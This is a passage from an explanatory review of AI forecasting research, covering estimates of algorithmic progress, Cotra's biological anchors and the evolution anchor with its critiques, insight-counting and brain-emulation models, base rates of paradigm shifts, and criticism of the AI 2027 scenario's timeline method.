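| Mixture of experts (only part of the model handles each token) | 2x |
| Better division of text into tokens | 1.68x |
| Normalisation; optimisers | less than 2x each |
| Learning-rate schedules | negligible |

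This table is roughly the closest thing to the catalogue requested in the list. It covers only language models, and its figures for datasets, tokens and mixture of experts come from other people's work. It stops in 2023, so it omits reasoning models, whose gain Ho and a colleague put at roughly 10x on some science and mathematics benchmarks. The table also provides little evidence about how often breakthroughs come, because one of them accounts for nearly three quarters of the measured gain.

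The 352x figure is also extrapolated from tiny models. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million, so a small error in either scaling exponent becomes a large one when extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might have helped the LSTMs. Ho thinks the result lends real support to the argument about scale, but doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper.

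If they are right, the claim that "algorithms improve 3x a year" is incomplete without a level of compute and a method to compare against. For example, the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because it's always 2x theirs. Small developers also gained much less than the headline rate implies, since the whole improvement at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have been only about 20x. And a lab that delays a training run to wait for better algorithms may gain less than Epoch assumed in its limit on run lengths.

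### How much of it is data

Better data is the other candidate. Beren Millidge argued for it in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though Millidge also saw signs that new architectures and optimisers were starting to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a publicly known training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe.

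Both changes together gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. That's much less than 12 times 3.7, the same pattern Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined improvements. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text probably matters more for small models, which have little capacity to waste. They also think the main value of better model designs was to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't measure.

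The yearly rates now look like this:

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Initial training, 2012–2023 | about 3x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gain over LSTMs as compute grows, 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
| Patel and Han | Small models, recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57x |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess, 2026) | All training, including later stages | about 10x |

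Ho's 80% interval for the last figure runs from 2x to 50x. The guess is higher partly because it includes what developers do after the initial training, such as teaching models to reason. Even so, Ho finds it hard to reconcile with how similar the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 look. The two models came out almost six years apart, so 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. Estimates can also agree without supporting each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known figures of 3x to 4x a year measure different things, one of them the cost of running models rather than training them.

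### The other four projects

Nobody seems to have surveyed how widely researchers use scaling laws or how late they took them up, but there is some indirect evidence. The recipe for OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, includes a series of small models for choosing the settings at each size. Companies also depart from Chinchilla's rule on purpose. Patel and Han say that frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" by that standard, because the rule minimises only training compute, and a smaller model with more training takes less compute to run.

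The question about compilers and other low-level software has no overall answer either. Estimates based on FLOP mostly leave out gains from this software. For example, FlashAttention carries out a central step in a transformer using less time and energy, without changing the number of operations that forecasters count. The chip's peak speed limits these gains. If a training run uses 30% of that speed, perfect software could make it only 3.3 times faster on the same chip at the same numerical precision.

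The parameter gap has closed. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues suggested that models in the gap needed more complicated ways of splitting work between chips, which made them poor value, and that developers after GPT-3 had mostly wanted to beat it with a larger model. It's still unclear which explanation was right. A chart in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026) includes Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 27 billion, Yi-1.5 with 34 billion and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. Parameter count has also become a less useful measure of a model, because mixture-of-experts models use far fewer parameters on each token than they have in total.

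The last project was for a student to collect samples of machine-made text and pictures from about 2000 onward, so that people could see the progress for themselves. Nobody seems to have made a collection that covers the whole period.

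## Questions about when transformative AI will arrive

The last five projects are about AI timelines, which depend partly on the rate of algorithmic progress. One concerns the evolution anchor in Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model.

### Biological anchors

Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods by comparing training with six quantities from biology. The medians below come from Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her draft. The weights come from the draft itself, because the summary swaps two of them.

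| Anchor | What it assumes training resembles | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Training a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
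| Long horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor is too low. To project when a developer could afford the compute, she assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending on a single training run could rise to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 47% by 2050, with a median of 2052.

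The evolution anchor is a product of three rough numbers. The first nervous systems appeared around 600 million years ago, which is about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor, and estimated that its nervous system performs 10⁴ FLOP/s and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time:

10¹⁶ s × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10²¹ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Humans hardly affect the total, because seven billion brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each come to slightly less than the worms' combined 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and the human population has been that large for only a tiny part of the period.

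Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* describes the result as a soft upper bound on what developers should need. Natural selection had no goal of producing intelligence, so people who aim for it should need less. Cotra pointed out that ecological niches set the size of animal populations, which were probably far larger than an efficient search would require, and that luck often decides which animals survive. The bound is soft because she might have left out some of what evolution did, such as processes inside cells before animals had many neurons. She knew of ways to improve on evolution but didn't lower her median estimate to account for them, partly to make up for such omissions.

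### What the evolution anchor leaves out

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that neurons respond to what an animal senses, so a rerun of evolution would have to simulate the world as well as the brains, just as a program that learns Go needs a board. Sempere didn't know how much computation this would add. Running the game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, a trivial addition, but a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere might take far more than current supercomputers can provide. He thought the error could be "many, many orders of magnitude".

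Cotra had considered the compute needed to simulate environments. Programs that played video games used roughly as much compute as the games themselves, and she saw no reason for the games' share to grow. One reader replied to Sempere that an environment using 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s would add less than half to the compute needed for the brains, which hardly matters on this scale. Divided over the Earth's surface, that would provide nearly 10¹² FLOP/s for every 10-metre by 10-metre square, about as much as a good graphics card. But giving each worm a modest graphics card would raise the total to about 10⁴⁸ FLOP. The estimate therefore depends on how much detail evolution needs, and nobody has a good way to find out.

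The other objection named in the list, from Ege Erdil, is that evolution may have produced intelligence on Earth by luck. Observers can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. If that happens on one planet in a billion, a developer who used 10⁴¹ FLOP to repeat Earth's history would probably fail. Erdil worried that this could make the estimate useless, since nobody can see the planets where evolution failed to do so.

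One reply is that the developer wouldn't need a billion reruns, because a single longer run can achieve more than many short ones. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, intelligence requires n improbable steps, and the chance of completing them all within a time T grows as Tⁿ while that chance is small. If a typical planet's chance is 10⁻²⁰, the run has to last about 10^(20/n) times as long to have a good chance. Hanson's best guess of six steps gives a factor of about 2,000, and his plausible range of three to twelve steps gives factors from about 5 million down to about 50.

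The correction might even be unnecessary. In Hanson's model the hard steps are on average equally far apart, which is about 300 million years on Earth. The changes that separate humans from other apes took about 10 million years, which is too fast for a hard step. Erdil wasn't sure whether those changes are what matters for general intelligence, but if they are, evolution didn't need much luck at that stage.

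### The 2023 review

Ahuja and Schmidt wrote their review during a 2023 mentorship programme run by Epoch and the Forecasting Research Institute, working about ten hours a week for two months. Their review is another case where Epoch's mentoring led to work on one of the 19 projects. The list may not have prompted it, though, because Sempere had already suggested in August 2022 that Epoch might take up the question.

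They tried to estimate how much compute it would take to simulate the environment, but gave up. They spent about five hours on present-day simulators but couldn't tell how the compute needed would grow with many more interacting parts. They spent another 15 or so looking for the simplest world that could produce intelligence. A smaller, simpler world would take less compute to simulate, but the estimate would no longer be based on what evolution actually did. Instead, they collected objections to the anchor and estimated their effects. Ahuja and Schmidt later posted the result as an unpolished draft.

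| Objection or alternative | Effect on the estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Add the cost of an environment (Sempere) | Adds 5 × 10²⁷ to at least 4 × 10²⁹; total unchanged |
| Simulate life and its surroundings atom by atom | 10⁶⁰ |
| Convert the Earth's energy into FLOP (Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ |
| Allow for luck (Erdil) | Up to 10⁴⁷ |
| Count all the brain designs evolution could explore | Higher, not quantified |
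| Evolution is an inefficient way to search | Lower; reduce the anchor's weight to 3% |
| New paradigms will replace today's methods | Ranges from a delay of more than 30 years to discarding the anchors |

The first row makes Sempere's objection look negligible, contrary to what he argued. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that row's figure for one copy of Minecraft, or one model of the atmosphere, running for a billion years. If 10²¹ animals shared that atmosphere model, it would perform one operation per animal about every nine months. An environment that used 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal would need as much compute as the brains, and a more detailed one would account for most of the total.

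The figure of 10⁶⁰ comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. It is based on one FLOP per second for each atom in ten billion people, multiplied by a million to account for other life and the environment. Ahuja and Schmidt consider the factor of a million arbitrary and one FLOP far too low. The bound doesn't seem useful, since most atoms in a human body have little to do with intelligence.

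Erdil's energy-based figure starts from the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ joules that the Earth takes in each year. According to the Landauer limit, erasing one bit of information takes at least k × T × ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This sets a ceiling on the computation that the energy could support. Erdil then lowers the ceiling by about 11 orders of magnitude, partly because living things operate far from the limit and evolution used little of the energy. This leaves 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years.

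Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human body or brain. They reasoned that an average joule of sunlight did less computing than a joule used by a person. This gave upper bounds of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the body's efficiency and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain's, both below Cotra's estimate.

But the method they describe should give a much larger number. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. A billion years of the Earth's energy is 4 × 10³³ joules, enough for 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP at that efficiency. Even the lowest estimate they cite for the brain's speed, 10¹² FLOP/s, gives 2 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Their bounds must depend on large further reductions that they don't explain, so the bounds are weak evidence that Cotra's figure is too high.

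### How the forecast has fared

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It was already the largest known in September 2025, when RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened for predictions. Developers often keep their figures secret, so larger runs may well exist. The evolution anchor is 200 trillion times larger than Grok 4's run. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. Closing the gap at that rate would take about 20 years, but Epoch expects the trend to hold only through 2030.

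By Cotra's count, training Grok 4 took as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution. That is also about 500 times the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. Ahuja and Schmidt made a similar comparison for GPT-4 and found it hard to take such huge requirements seriously when developers had achieved so much with far less computation. This suggests that the upper bound is very loose, though it doesn't contradict it.

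The anchors turned out to matter less than the assumptions about progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander notes that removing every anchor except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. Cotra's largest error was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch later estimated about 200%, or 3x. She had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

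Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, gave a median of 2043. With Epoch's figures for compute and algorithms, the median becomes 2030. That date depends on the 3x figure, which is uncertain, since other estimates range from about 1.6x to 10x. Still, a student trying to improve Cotra's forecast in 2022 would have done better to study algorithmic progress than the evolution anchor.

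### Counting insights and emulating brains

Epoch also asked for new versions of two older forecasts, the Median Group's count of insights and Anders Sandberg's simulation of brain emulation. Epoch considered both forecasts minor. For a review of timeline forecasts, Epoch asked its staff how much they trusted each model and averaged the answers. The review includes a figure from the forecasting site Metaculus dated 11 October 2022, five weeks before the list came out.

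| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Staff weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 50% |
| Semi-informative priors (a base rate from past AI research) | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 28% |
| Past jumps in economic growth | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 16% |
| Insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 3% |
| Brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 3% |

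The weighted average had a median of 2089. Forecasts based on judgement, without relying on a single model, averaged 2045, much closer to the dates people discuss now.

The Median Group's model treats AI as the product of accumulated insights, which it separates from growth in computing power. It uses past discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM and fits a straight line to the count since 1945. The user also needs a guess at the share f of the necessary insights that researchers already have. If they have accumulated at a steady rate for 80 years, the time left is

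80 × (1/f − 1) years.

That is nine years if researchers have 90% of the insights, 80 years if they have half and 720 years if they have a tenth. The median after the year 3000 therefore mostly reflects a guess about f, which nobody can measure. The better data that Sevilla, Ho and Heim wanted would improve the estimate of the rate but not this guess. The straight-line extrapolation is also questionable, because the easiest discoveries may have come first, while growing investment may bring later ones faster. Counting insights equally looks doubtful too, now that Gundlach and colleagues have attributed most of the algorithmic gain they measured to the transformer.

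Brain emulation means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. In Sandberg's model, this requires enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, sufficiently detailed scans, and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a working copy. The model is a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer draws a random date for meeting each requirement, and emulation arrives on the latest of the four dates. The spread of arrival dates over many runs is the forecast.

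The model draws the dates independently, so the chance of emulation by a given year is the product of four chances. If each requirement hypothetically had a 50% chance of being ready by 2060, the chance that all four were ready would be about 6%. It could be as high as 50% if the requirements advanced together, and Epoch thinks better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience. Sandberg also had to choose many of the distributions by judgement.

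Epoch considered the 2014 estimates outdated. Brain scanning has advanced since then. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, though a human brain has about 86 billion. Even a good forecast of brain emulation would be little help in predicting when AI will arrive, because AI doesn't require emulation. At most it would give a late date for the case where other methods fail, and companies would have less reason to fund emulation if other methods succeeded first.

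### The base rate of paradigm changes

Most of these forecasts assume that today's methods will keep improving, so a new paradigm could make them wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this criticism of biological anchors. A common reply is that researchers find better algorithms soon after they have enough compute to use them, so a compute forecast already accounts for many such changes.

Sevilla and colleagues suggested using Laplace's rule to get a base rate from a list of past paradigm shifts. The usual form of the rule gives an event that has happened s times in n trials a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of happening in the next trial. But paradigm shifts don't come in discrete trials, so it's unclear whether to count a month or a decade as one trial.

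Epoch's time-invariant version of the rule uses elapsed time instead. It assumes that shifts arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, with every order of magnitude of the rate equally likely beforehand. After n shifts in T years, where n is at least 1, the chance of another within t years is

1 − (T / (T + t))ⁿ.

AI research is usually dated from 1956, so T is 70 years. With an invented count of three shifts so far, the chance of another in the next decade is 1 − (70/80)³, or 33%. With eight, also invented, it's 66%.

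The calculation is quick, so nearly all the work is in deciding which changes to count as paradigm shifts. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Yudkowsky counts both LSTMs and transformers. Alexander sets a higher bar. He thinks the pace clearly changed with the reasoning models of 2024, but he doesn't think this was the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted. For someone worried about compute forecasts, only changes large enough to invalidate those forecasts are relevant, and there may be too few of them to give a useful base rate.

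Assuming a constant rate is another weakness, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson also built the semi-informative priors model, which has the same problem, and tested it with trials defined by researcher-years as well as by calendar years. In 2024, Sevilla asked for the base rate again and also asked which candidates for the next paradigm looked promising.

### Scenarios

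Sevilla, Ho and Heim wanted writers of the fictional vignettes to respect practical limits, for example by writing a story in which chips stop improving within a few years. The best-known work of this kind is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario about the years to 2026 in 2021, before the list appeared.

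AI 2027 follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. It has two endings, one where the company races ahead and one where it slows down. AI 2027 bases its plot on separate forecasts, including how much compute the leading companies would have and when an AI would surpass the best human programmers. One method it used for the programmer forecast was to extend METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

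The blogger titotal criticised this method in 2025 because some of the curves have the conclusion built in. In these curves, each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, all the later ones together add up to a finite time:

6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

The curve reaches tasks of infinite length after five years, however short the tasks are at the start. The authors revised their model but defended curves of this general shape. They argued that an AI that can do anything a human can has no longest task, so the trend has to reach infinity at some point. That's a fair argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't support 10% in particular, and the date depends heavily on that figure. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* credits the authors with being as open as possible about the limits of their approach.

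In the February 2026 retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander put the current range of forecasts for general AI at the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who expect today's methods to fail. He also reported a guess from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, that AI would have to handle tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months before it could begin seriously improving itself. By METR's measure, AI was then close to handling tasks that take people a day.
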